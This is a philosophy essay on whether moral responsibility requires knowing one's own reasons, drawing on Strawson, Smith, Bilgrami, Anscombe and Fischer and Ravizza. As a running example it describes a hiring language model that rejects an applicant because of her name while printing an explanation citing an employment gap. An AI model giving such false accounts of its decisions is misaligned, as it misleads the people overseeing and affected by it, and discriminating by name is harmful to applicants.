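# Does moral responsibility require understanding one's own reasons, and could a machine meet that condition?

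## Moral responsibility and four ways of understanding one's reasons

A person is morally responsible for what they do if others can fittingly praise or blame them for it. Someone can cause damage without being responsible in this sense, as when a two-year-old pulls a lamp off a table. Moral responsibility also differs from duty, which is what people mean when they say that rich countries have a responsibility towards poor ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, to judge a person responsible is roughly to credit them with certain powers and capacities and to see their behaviour as resulting from the exercise of those powers. Most philosophers think that normal adults have these powers and that very young children and other animals lack them, but they disagree about what the powers are. Many hold that one of them is the ability to understand, in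 some sense, one's reasons for acting.

Williams (2017), in *Responsibility, Rationality and Judgment*, finds the link in the vocabulary: "responsibility" contains "respond", "answerability" contains "answer", and "accountability" contains "account". He argues that other animals may retaliate when harmed but cannot say what they did and why, so it makes no sense to call them accountable. This is a fair point about animals, but agents that give fluent but false accounts of what they did and why are harder cases.

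Suppose a woman applies for the same kind of job at two companies. At the first, a hiring officer rejects her. When a colleague asks why, he sincerely cites a one-year gap in her employment. But he actually rejected her because of her name, which suggests a foreign family. He would have invited her to an interview if the same file had had a different name on it, and he has invited people with longer gaps. The second company screens applications with a language model, which outputs a rejection and a one-line explanation citing the gap. Here too, changing the name turns the rejection into an invitation, while filling in the missing year makes no difference.

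The applicant has a complaint against both companies. People naturally blame the officer, but want somebody to fix the model (or blame whoever put it to work). The officer was wrong about his reasons too, so it is not clear that we can justify this difference by saying that he understands his reasons and the model does not. Either he is less to blame than he seems, or the understanding that responsibility requires is something other than knowing what moved him.

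### Blame and the attitudes behind an act

Much of the recent work on blame goes back to *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture by the British philosopher P. F. Strawson (1963). Strawson wanted to reconcile those who thought blame would lose its justification if determinism were true (if the past and the laws of nature fixed everything that happens) with those who thought blame would still be justified. He discussed feelings before turning to freedom. People who deal with each other feel resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt. Bystanders feel indignation on someone else's behalf, and wrongdoers feel guilt. Strawson called such feelings reactive attitudes because they are reactions to the attitudes that other people show. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt just as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent only the contempt. Similarly, the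 applicant would still lose the job if the company had scrapped the post, but she would have nobody to resent.

Strawson then asked what makes resentment go away, and sorted the pleas into two groups. Some concern the particular injury: "He didn't know", "He was pushed", "They left him no alternative". These show only that the injury did not come from ill will, and the person remains a fully responsible agent. Others concern the agent: "He's only a child", "His mind has been systematically perverted". These give others reason to drop the reactive attitudes and take what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which the other person becomes someone to manage, cure or train. He wrote of such a person that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". An engineer looking at the hiring model already takes something like this attitude. Philosophers now call pleas about the injury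 excuses and pleas about the agent exemptions, labels that the American philosopher Gary Watson introduced.

The officer's likely plea, "I didn't realise it was her name", differs from an ordinary plea of ignorance. Ignorance usually excuses because it shows that the agent's regard for the victim was in order. The man who did not see your hand, for example, was not slighting you. The officer's ignorance doesn't show this, because he failed to notice the slight itself, which was there whether he noticed it or not.

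In a later account of resentment, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Gideon Rosen holds that to resent someone is in part to think that they showed an objectionable pattern of concern, and that the resentment is fitting only if this thought is true. By that test, the applicant's resentment is fitting if the officer held her name against her, whatever he believes about why he rejected her. Rosen holds that resentment also includes the thought that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer for the wrong, which he considers unfair to anyone who lacked the capacity to recognise and respond to the reasons for acting better. On this account, blame requires some understanding, in the form of a capacity to recognise moral reasons, but does not require the wrongdoer to know his own motive.

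### Attributability, answerability and accountability

People talk past each other about the understanding that responsibility needs partly because "responsible" may cover several relations. Watson drew the first division in 1996, between attributability and accountability. As Levy explains in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an act is attributable to someone if it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. She is accountable for it if others can fairly impose sanctions on her. Because accountability depends on fairness, Watson suggested going easier on a person whose squalid upbringing made it overwhelmingly difficult to develop any respect for the standards she broke, even if her act expresses exactly what she values.

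Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, added answerability as another relation. Someone is answerable for an act when others can assess, and respond to, the reasons she takes to justify it. His example of attributability without answerability is the mother of a serial killer who judges her son worthless and cannot stop caring about him. We can learn a lot about her from her love, but there is no point in asking her to justify it. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, ties attributability to assessments of character, answerability to assessments of judgement, and accountability to assessments of regard for others. An unusual agent can then be responsible in one sense and not in another, so a blanket yes or no may be the wrong kind of answer for machines.

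In a reply with the same main title, *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Smith (2012) argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She doubts the example of the mother because a woman who gave the boy up at birth and never saw him again would presumably feel no such devotion. The mother's devotion therefore rests on their shared history, which she could cite. Smith takes accountability to be answerability in cases where someone has broken an obligation to others.

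On Smith's reading, Shoemaker thinks it makes sense to demand an answer only from someone who is consciously aware of the evaluative judgements behind her attitude and endorses them. Smith disagrees. Her counterexample, which closely resembles the hiring officer, is a person with sincere egalitarian beliefs who still finds herself taking someone's race as a reason not to hire them. Smith thinks it makes sense to demand that this person justify herself, because what people avow does not settle what they treat as a justification. On Smith's view, the agent need not have reflected on her reasons at the time or remember them afterwards. It is enough that she had such reasons and that others can reasonably expect her to defend them.

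Smith seems to have the stronger argument here. It would be strange if the applicant's question, "Why did you hold my name against me?", stopped making sense because the officer had not noticed doing so. But she assumes that quick, unreflective reactions contain something like a judgement about reasons, and she concedes that no experiment had yet settled whether they do. If they are closer to reflexes, there is no judgement for the officer to justify.

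### Control, knowledge and the reasons for an act

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, most theorists accept at least two conditions on any kind of moral responsibility. First, the agent must have the right sort of control over what it does, which force or coercion can take away. On one influential account, called guidance control, this control depends on whether the agent's own decision process responds to reasons. Second, the agent must know certain things, such as what it is doing and which moral reasons bear on the act.

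It would be easy to assume that "certain things" includes one's own motive. The usual lists do not include it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) works through the case of John, who presses a button on a wall and so starts the treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks her arm. For John to deserve blame, he plausibly has to be aware of four things:

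- what he is doing (he is starting a treadmill, not switching on a light)
- the moral significance of doing it
- its likely consequences
- the alternatives open to him

Philosophers dispute each item. On moral significance, some require the agent to believe that the act is wrong, while others require only awareness of the features that make it wrong, such as the fact that it will hurt Mary. But none of these disputes is about whether John knows why he pressed the button.

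The hiring officer passes most of this test. He knows that he is rejecting an applicant, that she will not get the job, and that he could have invited her. The difficulty is whether he knows the moral significance of what he is doing. Turning someone down over a gap in employment may be harsh but permissible, whereas turning her down over her name is discrimination. If the motive makes the act wrong, then being aware of what makes it wrong requires being aware of the motive, and the test already includes a requirement of self-knowledge. One could reply that the wrong lies elsewhere, for example in treating her worse than others with the same record, which the officer could have seen by comparing files. Still, the standard knowledge condition may require awareness of motives in cases where motives make the moral difference.

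We need to distinguish two kinds of reasons. A normative reason is a consideration that counts for or against doing something. A motivating reason is a consideration that an agent actually acted on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it. If the minister acts to enrich her husband, who sells low-sugar drinks, that is her motivating reason, and it doesn't justify the tax. Motivating reasons can also rest on false beliefs. Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful.

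In the hiring case, the name is not a normative reason, and the gap is at most a weak one. It is harder than it looks to say which of them was the officer's motivating reason. Logins (2022), in *Stage Setting*, considers a selector who picks candidate A on the grounds that A has all the skills the job needs, although candidate B has them too. Logins suggests that the skills may be the selector's motivating reason, but that an implicit bias against B explains the choice. On a similar description of the hiring officer, he acted in light of the gap, as he claims, and is ignorant only of a further cause. On Smith's description, he took the name itself as counting against the applicant, without being aware that he did. Which description is better depends on whether he held the name against her or it influenced him without figuring as a consideration. The case is most instructive on Smith's description,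 where the name is his motivating reason and he does not know it. But on either description, he is mistaken about what made the difference.

### Knowing what one is doing and knowing why

The officer knows that he is rejecting an applicant but does not know why. Someone can therefore know what he is doing without knowing his reasons for doing it. Strawson already distinguished these two kinds of knowledge. He has a defender of ordinary freedom list some facts that nobody disputes, including that people often know just what they are doing and, separately, that the reasons people think they have "often really are their reasons and not their rationalizations".

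Elizabeth Anscombe and other followers of Wittgenstein argued that reasons are not causes, because people do not usually find out their reasons by investigation. As Logins recounts their argument, we discover causes by watching one thing follow another and repeating the experiment, but we know our own reasons without observation, rather as we know about our own bodies. Donald Davidson's reply in 1963 changed most people's minds. He argued that a person can have two reasons for doing something and act on only one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who vacuums early in the morning, aware both that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. If she acted on only one of these reasons, Davidson's view was that it was the one that caused her to vacuum.

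If that is right, an agent that says why it acted is making a claim about causes, and it can be wrong about causes, including those inside its own head. Davidson's argument shows that even a person who knows exactly what she is doing, and could list every consideration she had in view, can be wrong about why she acted. It does not show that people often are wrong about this, or that they have no special way of knowing it.

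Most philosophers agree that an agent cannot act in the light of a fact unless it believes the fact, or perhaps knows it. But being aware of a fact that is one's reason is different from being aware that it is one's reason. The officer must have read the name to act on it as a consideration, but it does not follow that he knows he acted on it.

### Four readings

"Understanding one's own reasons" can mean at least the following.

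- Responsiveness: what the agent does changes suitably when the reasons change.
- Recognition: the agent takes a consideration as counting for or against an act.
- Self-knowledge of reasons: the agent knows which considerations actually moved it.
- Moral understanding: the agent grasps why a consideration makes an act right or wrong, well enough to judge new cases.

Responsiveness concerns normative reasons, and it requires behaviour to change suitably, not merely to change. The officer's decisions change with the name on the file, but since a name is no reason to reject anybody, that change counts against his responsiveness. Responsiveness depends on how behaviour varies across actual and possible situations, so an observer can test for it without asking the agent anything. People can be highly responsive with little other understanding of their reasons. *Moral Agency without Consciousness*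 (Semler, 2025) mentions the driver who is not aware of every press of the brake or turn of the wheel. Such a driver, deep in conversation on a familiar road, might ease off the pedal as the surface gets slippery, but would not have done so if the road had been dry. The driver responds to the slipperiness without ever taking it as a reason for anything.

Perhaps the driver did faintly take a consideration as a reason, depending on what doing so involves. Some philosophers say it is believing that the consideration is a reason. Others say it is more like perception, in that the consideration just seems to favour the act. If seeming is enough, recognition covers more behaviour, possibly including the movement of the driver's foot and some of what animals do. Warren Quinn imagined a clearer case of someone without recognition, a man with a brute disposition to turn on radios who sees nothing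 to be said for turning them on. The man does not seem to be acting for a reason. An agent can have recognition and still be badly mistaken about what counts, as Othello is.

Recognition without self-knowledge is common. Suppose the woman with the vacuum cleaner thinks she started because she was short of time, when she actually started because of the neighbour. She took both considerations as reasons, but she is wrong about which one moved her. Williams gives the example of a jealous man who interferes with his former lover out of spite and tells himself that he is acting out of legitimate concern. Williams does not think this excuses the man, and few people would.

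"Knows" in the definition of self-knowledge excludes lucky guesses. An officer who blamed every rejection on the applicant's name after taking a course on bias would be right about this rejection, but only by accident. Responsibility itself may not require more than true belief. Rosen describes a man who poisons his wife with arsenic he bought from a notorious liar. The man isn't justified in believing that it is arsenic, but it is, and his poor evidence doesn't seem to make him any less guilty.

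A person can know his own reasons without having moral understanding. Suppose a purchasing clerk refuses all gifts from suppliers because the staff code forbids them, and knows that this is his reason. When a supplier offers the clerk's daughter a summer job, which the code does not mention, he has no idea what to think, because he never saw what was wrong with the gifts. He knows the rule but lacks the grasp of its point that moral understanding requires. The philosopher Alison Hills has broken that grasp down into a list of abilities. A bigot who turns down an applicant because of her name, and will tell anyone who asks, also knows his reason but lacks moral understanding.

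A person can have moral understanding without self-knowledge. Suppose the hiring officer runs his company's training on fair recruitment. He can explain why a name should not count, he gives sound advice on cases nobody has thought of before, and he would have caught a colleague doing what he did. Even so, he did not know what moved him that afternoon.

So some of the four readings include others, but they do not form a series in which each includes all the earlier ones. Moral understanding includes recognition, because grasping why a consideration makes an act wrong requires taking it to count against the act, at least morally. Self-knowledge also includes recognition if acting for a reason always involves seeing something to be said for the act. That view is popular, though Kieran Setiya and others reject it, and it still allows some cases of self-knowledge without recognition. For example,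 an officer who learned from an audit that names had been swaying him would know what had moved him, but might truthfully say that he had never counted a name against anyone.

Responsiveness is even less closely tied to the other three. A smoker can take her cough as a reason to stop but still light up, so recognizing a reason does not guarantee a response on a given occasion, and neither does moral understanding. But if, over a lifetime, nothing an agent supposedly took as a reason ever affected what it did or was inclined to do, one would start to doubt that it took those things as reasons. Self-knowledge guarantees only that the consideration the agent identifies made a difference. The bigot knows that his decisions reliably depend on names, but this does not make him any more responsive to reasons.

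Self-knowledge and moral understanding can each occur without the other, so an argument for requiring one is not an argument for requiring the other. Susan Wolf, for example, argues that a person whose upbringing left him unable to appreciate right and wrong is not responsible for the resulting conduct. If she is right, responsibility requires moral understanding or something near it, but the man who mistakes his spite for concern is no less responsible. Similarly, one can test the hiring model's responsiveness by altering files and watching the output, but this does not show whether the model takes anything as counting against an applicant, or whether its printed explanation is connected to what produced the rejection.

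### Capacity and exercise

Each of the four ways of understanding one's reasons can be something an agent does on a particular occasion or something it is able to do. Semler makes this distinction about consciousness. Earlier writers had mostly asked whether people need to be conscious of particular things when they exercise moral agency, while Semler asks whether an entity without any consciousness could have the capacity for it. It is far more plausible that moral responsibility requires the ability to understand one's reasons than that it requires understanding them on each occasion.

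The main reason not to require understanding on each occasion is that people do so much without thinking. Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas describe Randy, who promises on the phone to pick up some bourbon, starts thinking about a paper he is writing, and drives straight past the shop. He never decided to break his promise, so he had no reason for breaking it that he could understand. Still, he owes an apology, and it would be natural to speak of forgiving him. Requiring understanding on each occasion would excuse Randy, along with anyone who blurts out something cruel. It would also let people escape blame by deliberately not thinking about what they were doing, as critics of strict awareness requirements point out.

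Philosophers who take the capacity seriously therefore hold that an agent meets the knowledge condition if it was aware of what mattered, or if it should have been and could have been, given the evidence and its own abilities. George Sher gives the example of a mother who leaves the dog in a hot car while she sorts out a crisis at her children's school and, without any ill will, forgets it for hours. Neil Levy and Matthew Talbert doubt the verdict that she is to blame. They suspect that people see the suffering dog and wrongly infer that she did not care enough, though an experiment by Murray and colleagues suggests otherwise. Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman, require conscious awareness of wrongdoing somewhere in the history of the act, and accept that much ordinary blame is then a mistake. Their position is consistent, but it would excuse a great many other people along with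 the hiring officer.

The capacity reading also fits Strawson's distinction between exemptions and excuses. A child is exempt because they cannot yet do what the reactive attitudes demand, while an adult who can do it but fails on a bad day needs an excuse. People who ask whether a machine could be responsible are usually asking whether it would be exempt, which depends on what it can do. If it is not exempt, what it did on a particular occasion affects how much blame, if any, that act deserves.

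Capacities are still hard to identify. Williams observes that even a well-socialised racist can probably follow an argument from fairness if somebody finds the right way to approach him, so it is hard to say what he is "unable" to see. He also notes an uncomfortable result. If less ability meant less responsibility, the people who behave worst most often would be the least answerable for it. For self-knowledge, it is hard to say how specific the capacity must be. The officer can generally say why he turned someone down, and he may be right nearly every time except when a foreign name is on the file. He could have found the pattern by going through his old decisions, but a colleague could have found it in the same way. If his capacity is only an ability to investigate himself from the outside, someone who thinks that responsible agents must know why they act will probably want more.

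## The argument that responsible agents must know why they act

In *Self-Knowledge and Resentment* (2006), Akeel Bilgrami argued that nobody can justifiably resent an act unless the person who did it knew which beliefs and desires lay behind it. He thinks philosophers are wrong to leave this condition out, as they usually do, when they list what a person must know to deserve blame. If he is right, responsibility requires people to know their reasons each time they act, not just to have a general ability to know them.

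Bilgrami (2010), in *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, presents the argument as an extension of Strawson's. On his reading of Strawson, anyone who resents an act presupposes that the other person did it freely. Bilgrami adds that they also presuppose that the person knew what she was doing and what led her to do it. His main aim is to explain why people seem to know their own beliefs and desires without having to check, and he thinks the explanation has to do with their being agents whom others can hold to account.

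### Bilgrami's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Others can justifiably blame an agent for an act only if she knows that she is doing it.
2. They can justifiably blame her only if she also knows the beliefs and desires that rationalise the act (that is, the ones that show what she saw in doing it).
3. People do sometimes justifiably blame each other.
4. So people sometimes know the beliefs and desires behind their acts, and they know them whenever others could justifiably blame them for what they did.

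The first premise is plausible. In *Transparency, Responsibility, and Self-Knowledge*, Jackman imagines coming home and turning on the light, unaware that someone has rewired the switch to set off a bomb. The explosion kills a room full of people, but he is not to blame. People are sometimes to blame for what they do unawares, as Randy is when he forgets to buy the bourbon he promised, but Bilgrami could restrict the premise to things people do on purpose.

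The second premise does not follow from the first, so it needs its own defence. Bar-On (2007), in a review of *Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, identifies the idea that connects them, which is that knowing what one is doing involves knowing one's reasons for doing it. The hiring officer, however, knew that he was rejecting an applicant but was wrong about why.

A manager might dismiss a member of her team out of envy while sincerely believing that she is doing it because his work is poor. Clients have started asking for him instead of her, and she has kept people whose figures are worse than his. She knows that she is dismissing him and how it will harm him, but not that she is acting out of envy. According to the second premise, he cannot justifiably resent her for the dismissal, though he could if she had noticed her envy and gone ahead anyway.

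Most people would find this hard to accept. Krista Lawlor objected in her review of the book that when someone harms another person out of spite and deceives herself about it, we fault her for the spite as well as for her ignorance. Bilgrami concedes that people often feel this way but denies that they are justified. He acknowledges that his view seems to rule out any moral counterpart of strict liability, the legal doctrine under which someone can be liable for harm without being at fault. But the dismissed man thinks the manager was at fault because she held his success against him, so he isn't asking for strict liability.

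Bilgrami's own test for justified resentment also seems to favour the dismissed man. Strawson thought that the reactive attitudes as a whole need no justification, because we cannot imagine living without them. Bilgrami finds this complacent. He thinks we can imagine it, and that we therefore have to justify resentment by appeal to other things we value, such as friendship. A friend might keep belittling you in company because your success bothers him, while believing he is only teasing. It would be a strange friendship if you could justifiably resent this only after he understood his motive, since often he will understand it only because you resented what he did.

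### Commitments and dispositions

Bilgrami might reply that the manager's envy is the wrong kind of state to use against him. He thinks that words like "belief" and "desire" are ambiguous. A desire to smoke may be an urge, which is a disposition, or tendency to act in a certain way in the right conditions, or it may be a commitment, which is thinking that one should smoke. If someone never reaches for a cigarette, even when a packet is in front of her and nothing stops her, we would doubt that she has the urge. But someone who is committed to visiting her mother every week may miss half the visits and still be committed, as long as she accepts criticism for missing them and tries to do better. Bilgrami concludes that people must know their own commitments, because nobody can try to live up to a commitment she doesn't know she has.

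Bilgrami uses this distinction to deal with self-deception. A woman sincerely says that she believes she is healthy, but her friends can see from her behaviour that she is anxious about her health. Bilgrami prefers to say that she has two conflicting beliefs, rather than that she is wrong about what she believes. She is committed to the belief that she is healthy, and she knows this. She also has a belief that she may be ill, which shows in her behaviour but which she does not know about. Her statement is sincere because she would accept criticism if someone pointed out that her behaviour didn't fit it. Having the commitment also requires only that she be prepared to accept that criticism, so if she sincerely avows a commitment, she has it.

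We can describe the manager in the same way. She is committed to dismissing people only for poor work, and she would be ashamed to learn that she had done anything else. On Bilgrami's account, when she says what she considers a good reason for dismissing someone, she is right. But she can still be wrong about why she dismissed *him*, because, as Davidson pointed out, a person can have one reason for doing something and act on another.

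The distinction does not make it fair to blame her for her envy either, because Bilgrami applies his second premise to dispositions as well as commitments. He holds that we can justifiably resent what someone does out of an urge or tendency only if she knows that she has it. A premise limited to commitments would be easier to believe, but then it would no longer follow that responsible agents must know what moved them.

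Two commentators questioned Bilgrami's reliance on the idea of a commitment. Thomas Baldwin observed that it is incoherent to think "I believe that it's raining, but it isn't", but not odd to want another cigarette without intending to have one. He concluded that a desire involves a commitment only if the person endorses it, and Bilgrami replied that he had said much the same. Calvin Normore thought he had some commitments he had never undertaken, such as those to his family, and others he had undertaken but did not acknowledge. Bilgrami answered that he does not count something as a person's commitment until she acknowledges it. This answer defends the claim that people know their commitments partly by definition, and it does not cover states like envy that people have without acknowledging them.

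### Jackman's criticism and what survives it

Jackman grants the Strawsonian form of the argument and asks how much self-knowledge it would establish. Bilgrami's full conclusion is that people know their beliefs and desires *to the extent that* those states, or the acts they lead to, are justifiable targets of the reactive attitudes. He needs this restriction because people may unknowingly act on the repressed beliefs that psychoanalysts describe. Since he thinks nobody is to blame for such acts, repressed beliefs are not counterexamples.

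Jackman points out that the restriction also applies to aspects of a single conscious thought. Suppose a man plans to drown a puppy in a tub of water. On some theories of meaning, what he is thinking depends partly on the chemistry of the stuff he calls "water", about which he may know nothing. But drowning the puppy in another liquid that looked the same would be just as bad. Bilgrami's argument therefore gives no reason to suppose that the man knows this aspect of his thought. It shows at most that he knows the aspects that matter for blame.

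Whether this helps the manager's victim depends on what she is to blame for. If she is to blame for treating him worse than colleagues with poorer figures, then she knew, or could easily have found out, everything that mattered, and her envy is just another aspect of her thinking that she did not need to know about. If the envy is itself part of what the victim can blame her for, as Lawlor's objection suggests, Jackman's restriction doesn't help, because Jackman too says that people are morally to blame only for what is transparent to them. But he adds in a note that he is ignoring cases where someone is negligent in being unaware of what she is doing. The manager may be one of those cases, since she had good reason to wonder whether she was being fair to a man who was taking her clients and failed to do so.

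I would not want to throw out the whole argument, and no reader needs to.

 

Some weaker claims survive. Others can usually blame someone for doing something on purpose only if she knew she was doing it. Self-knowledge also seems to affect how much blame she deserves, since the manager would have behaved worse if she had noticed her envy and dismissed the man anyway. Bilgrami's account of commitment also describes an ability that responsible agents plausibly need. If a colleague shows the manager that she acted from envy, she can see this as a failure by her own standards, accept the criticism and try to do better. Others could correct the behaviour of an agent that could never do this, but they would have little reason to complain to it. The manager, however, has this ability even while she is ignorant of her envy.

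### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) suggests another argument that responsible agents know why they act. Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. This sense is hard to define exactly. "Because I was startled" can explain why someone knocked a cup off a table, but it does not give a reason for doing so. One sign that the question does not apply is that the person can reject it by saying "I did not know I was doing that".

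*Answerability without Answers* (Hubbs, 2013) retells Anscombe's example of a man who is pumping water into a house, unaware that someone has poisoned the water. If we ask why he is moving the lever up and down, he can tell us that he is pumping water. If we ask why he is poisoning the people inside, he will say that he didn't know he was. The same action has many descriptions, and he knows what he is doing only under some of them. The example may seem to show that agents who act intentionally, and so can be asked for their reasons, must know what those reasons are.

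But "I did not know I was doing that" is about *what* the person was doing. The manager knew she was dismissing him, so the question "Why?" still applies when she gives the wrong answer. Anscombe even accepted "For no particular reason" as an answer, comparing it to saying "None" when someone asks how much money is in your pocket. *Reflection and Responsibility* (Hieronymi, 2013) offers an explanation. Asking for someone's reasons assumes that she settled the question of whether to do the thing. If she didn't know she was doing it, she presumably never settled that question, unless people can make decisions unconsciously. Being wrong about her reasons does not cast the same doubt on whether she decided.

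A defender of the argument could describe the manager's act differently. If her aim was to get rid of a rival, then that is what she was doing, and she could sincerely say she did not know it. Perhaps, then, she did not intentionally get rid of a rival. But she did intentionally dismiss the man, which is why he lost his job, and he can still ask her why she did it.

### Endorsing one's motives

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard argues that people can step back from an impulse and examine it. Once they do, the impulse no longer dominates them, and they need a reason to act on it. A reflective agent therefore has to endorse her motives, and she can hardly endorse a motive that she doesn't know about. Hieronymi notes that Korsgaard's views on responsibility are subtle, but takes her to hold that responsibility requires this freedom to step back from an impulse and decide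 whether to act on it. This reflects the common thought that people, unlike dogs, are responsible for what they do because they can examine what moves them and decide whether to go along with it.

Hieronymi objects that reflection cannot explain why we are responsible for our actions. Being aware of a motive does not give anyone control over it, since a creature might be able to watch its instincts at work without being able to interfere. To have control, it must also be able to change its motives to fit its view of what they should be. But making such a change is itself an intentional action, and responsibility for intentional actions is what we were trying to explain. A dog owner, for example, is responsible for her dog's behaviour partly because she can affect it through what she does. She cannot be responsible for all her own actions in that same way, because her responsibility for each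 action would then depend on a further action, without end.

Korsgaard's defenders might say that reflection is a special kind of activity, not an ordinary action. Hieronymi is willing to grant this, but she asks why people need this activity to be responsible, when they could simply be responsible for deciding what to do.

One could also make the weaker claim that responsibility requires endorsement, even if endorsement does not explain responsibility. But the manager did step back and ask herself whether poor work was a good enough reason to dismiss someone. She decided that it was, and so endorsed a motive she wasn't acting on. If responsibility requires her to endorse her actual motive, she is not responsible for the dismissal, and Huckleberry Finn gets no credit for helping Jim escape from slavery, since he thinks it is wrong to help. If it is enough to endorse what she takes to be her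 motive, she can be responsible without knowing why she acted.

### Answering for what one did

The remaining argument appeals to answerability. To be responsible for an act is to be open to a demand to justify it. Justifying it means giving one's reasons, and nobody can give reasons she does not know. So a responsible agent must know her reasons.

The first step comes from a family of views that includes T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) and the work of Smith and Hieronymi. But Smith denies that the person must be aware of her reasons, and observes that Scanlon later stopped tying moral criticism to a demand for justification. Hieronymi gives the example of someone who leaves a conference early and says there was nothing else worth seeing. We normally assume that this was her reason, but Hieronymi notes that she could be "sincere but mistaken". She is answerable for leaving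 because she settled the question of whether to leave, even if she is wrong about how she settled it.

Shoemaker comes closer to accepting the argument. He thinks it is pointless to demand a justification from someone who, as he is, cannot offer one. Hubbs disagrees. He argues that it makes sense to ask a person who destroys a couch to justify himself, even if he turns out to have nothing to say, though it would make no sense to ask a puppy. Hubbs draws on what Anscombe called "curious cases", in which someone accepts "Why?" as a fair question but has no answer to it. Someone who fears spiders while knowing they are harmless cannot justify his fear. Hubbs thinks this lack of justification is exactly what is wrong with the fear, so it is no reason to stop asking for one.

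The argument also blurs the difference between justifying an act and explaining what caused it. Smith points out that "Why are you so short?" can at most be a request for an explanation, since it makes no sense to ask people to justify their height. "Why did you dismiss me?" could be a request for either. If the man wants a justification, the manager can try to give him one without knowing what caused her to act. She can compare his figures with those of the people she kept and work out whether they warranted dismissal. If they did, she can defend the decision, even though the figures played no part in it. If they didn't, she can admit it and offer him his job back. She is weighing the considerations as she would if she had not yet decided. Experiments suggest that people often give false accounts of why they acted, but such an account may still cite a good reason for the act.

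The manager's successor could review the same file and reach the same verdict, yet the successor is not responsible for the dismissal. Answering for an act must therefore involve more than assessing it. The difference between the two women is that the manager made the decision, so it is hers to stand by or take back, even though she doesn't know her motive.

The man may not care about the figures, though. He may want to know what she had against him, and she cannot tell him that without knowing what moved her. Weighing the figures afresh won't reveal that, and if she is still envious, she may also misjudge them. But it doesn't follow that he was wrong to ask. She still owes him an answer, just as a debtor who cannot find the money still owes it.

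Some philosophers think that people learn their motives by weighing reasons. *Knowing our Reasons*, a thesis from the University of Southampton, argues that we find out our reason for believing something by considering what justifies believing it. Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement*, similarly connects self-knowledge with making up one's own mind, not just observing it. This method works well when people act on reasons they think are good. Someone who wonders why she is carrying an umbrella will think of the forecast, and the forecast probably was her reason. But the manager would think of the man's figures and wrongly conclude that they were her reason.

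To find out whether she was envious, the manager would do better to look at the evidence a colleague would use, such as whom she has kept and how she talks about the man. But knowing her motive in this way is not the same as answering for it. In *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, Moran asks whether viewing oneself as a spectator would is a way of evading responsibility for one's attitudes. It can be. If the manager tells the man "Apparently I was envious" in the tone of someone passing on a test result, she has given him the correct explanation but hasn't told him whether she thinks she wronged him.

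## The argument that responding to reasons is enough

The manager who dismissed a rival out of envy seems blameworthy even though she did not know her motive, so something else must explain why it makes sense to blame her. One candidate is how she makes decisions. She notices most of the considerations that bear on running a team and can act on them, which a small child could not do. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza turned this idea into a theory, which Williams treats as the most developed of its kind.

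### Guidance control

The theory starts from a distinction between two kinds of control. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, illustrates it with a driver who turns right. In an ordinary car, he steers to the right and could have steered to the left. In another car, the steering has a fault he doesn't know about, and the car would go right even if he tried to steer it elsewhere. He never tries, so the fault has no effect, and he guides this car exactly as he would the ordinary one. Fischer says the driver has guidance control in both cars but has regulative control, the power to make the car go a different way, only in the ordinary one. He argues that moral responsibility requires only guidance control. If he is right, determinism would not rule out responsibility merely by making people unable to do otherwise.

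An agent has guidance control of an act when the act issues from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. "Mechanism" here just means the way the act came about, such as ordinary deliberation, habit or hypnosis. To find out whether a mechanism responds to reasons, we hold it fixed, imagine different circumstances, and ask what the agent would notice and do. As Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the theory, a moderately responsive mechanism has two features:

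- Regular receptivity: in a range of possible situations where the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, she recognises that reason. These situations form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons are moral ones.
- Weak reactivity: in at least one possible situation, she recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. The reason need not be moral.

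Todd and Tognazzini give the example of someone who pays $50 for a concert ticket. If she could see that $5 million was too much but not that $6 million was, her way of deciding would be so strange that we would doubt she was responsible for buying the ticket. Responding to reasons in more cases would not always make the pattern less strange. Michael McKenna mentions a woman who would refuse to help a man only if he was wearing a Yankees cap, had just been singing a Beatles song, or smelled of garlic. Fischer and Ravizza suggest asking whether a sane and reasonable interviewer could make sense of a person's pattern of responses.

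Suppose the ticket buyer is called Anna, and she has promised to look after her sister's children on the night of the concert.

| What if... | Does Anna see sufficient reason not to buy? | Does she buy? | What this tells us |
|---|---|---|---|
| the ticket costs $50 (the actual case) | Yes, her promise | Yes | This is the act her sister may resent |
| the ticket costs $5 million | Yes | No | She can act on a reason, so she is weakly reactive |
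| the ticket costs $6 million | Yes | No | The reasons she sees form a sensible pattern |
| her sister needs her help in order to have an operation | Yes | Yes | She can see moral reasons even when she ignores them |
| a hypnotist has told her to buy it | No | Yes | Nothing, because a different mechanism is at work |

Anna has both features, even though she ignores her sister's claims both times they come up. The theory allows this because it sets a higher standard for seeing reasons than for acting on them. An agent who sees one reason may be unable to see others, as in the $6 million case. But Fischer and Ravizza hold that reactivity, the capacity to act on reasons, is "all of a piece", so a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise can react to any. A low standard for reactivity also fits ordinary blame. We blame people most readily when they see what they ought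 to do and do something else, and a theory that required them to act reliably on the reasons they see would excuse them.

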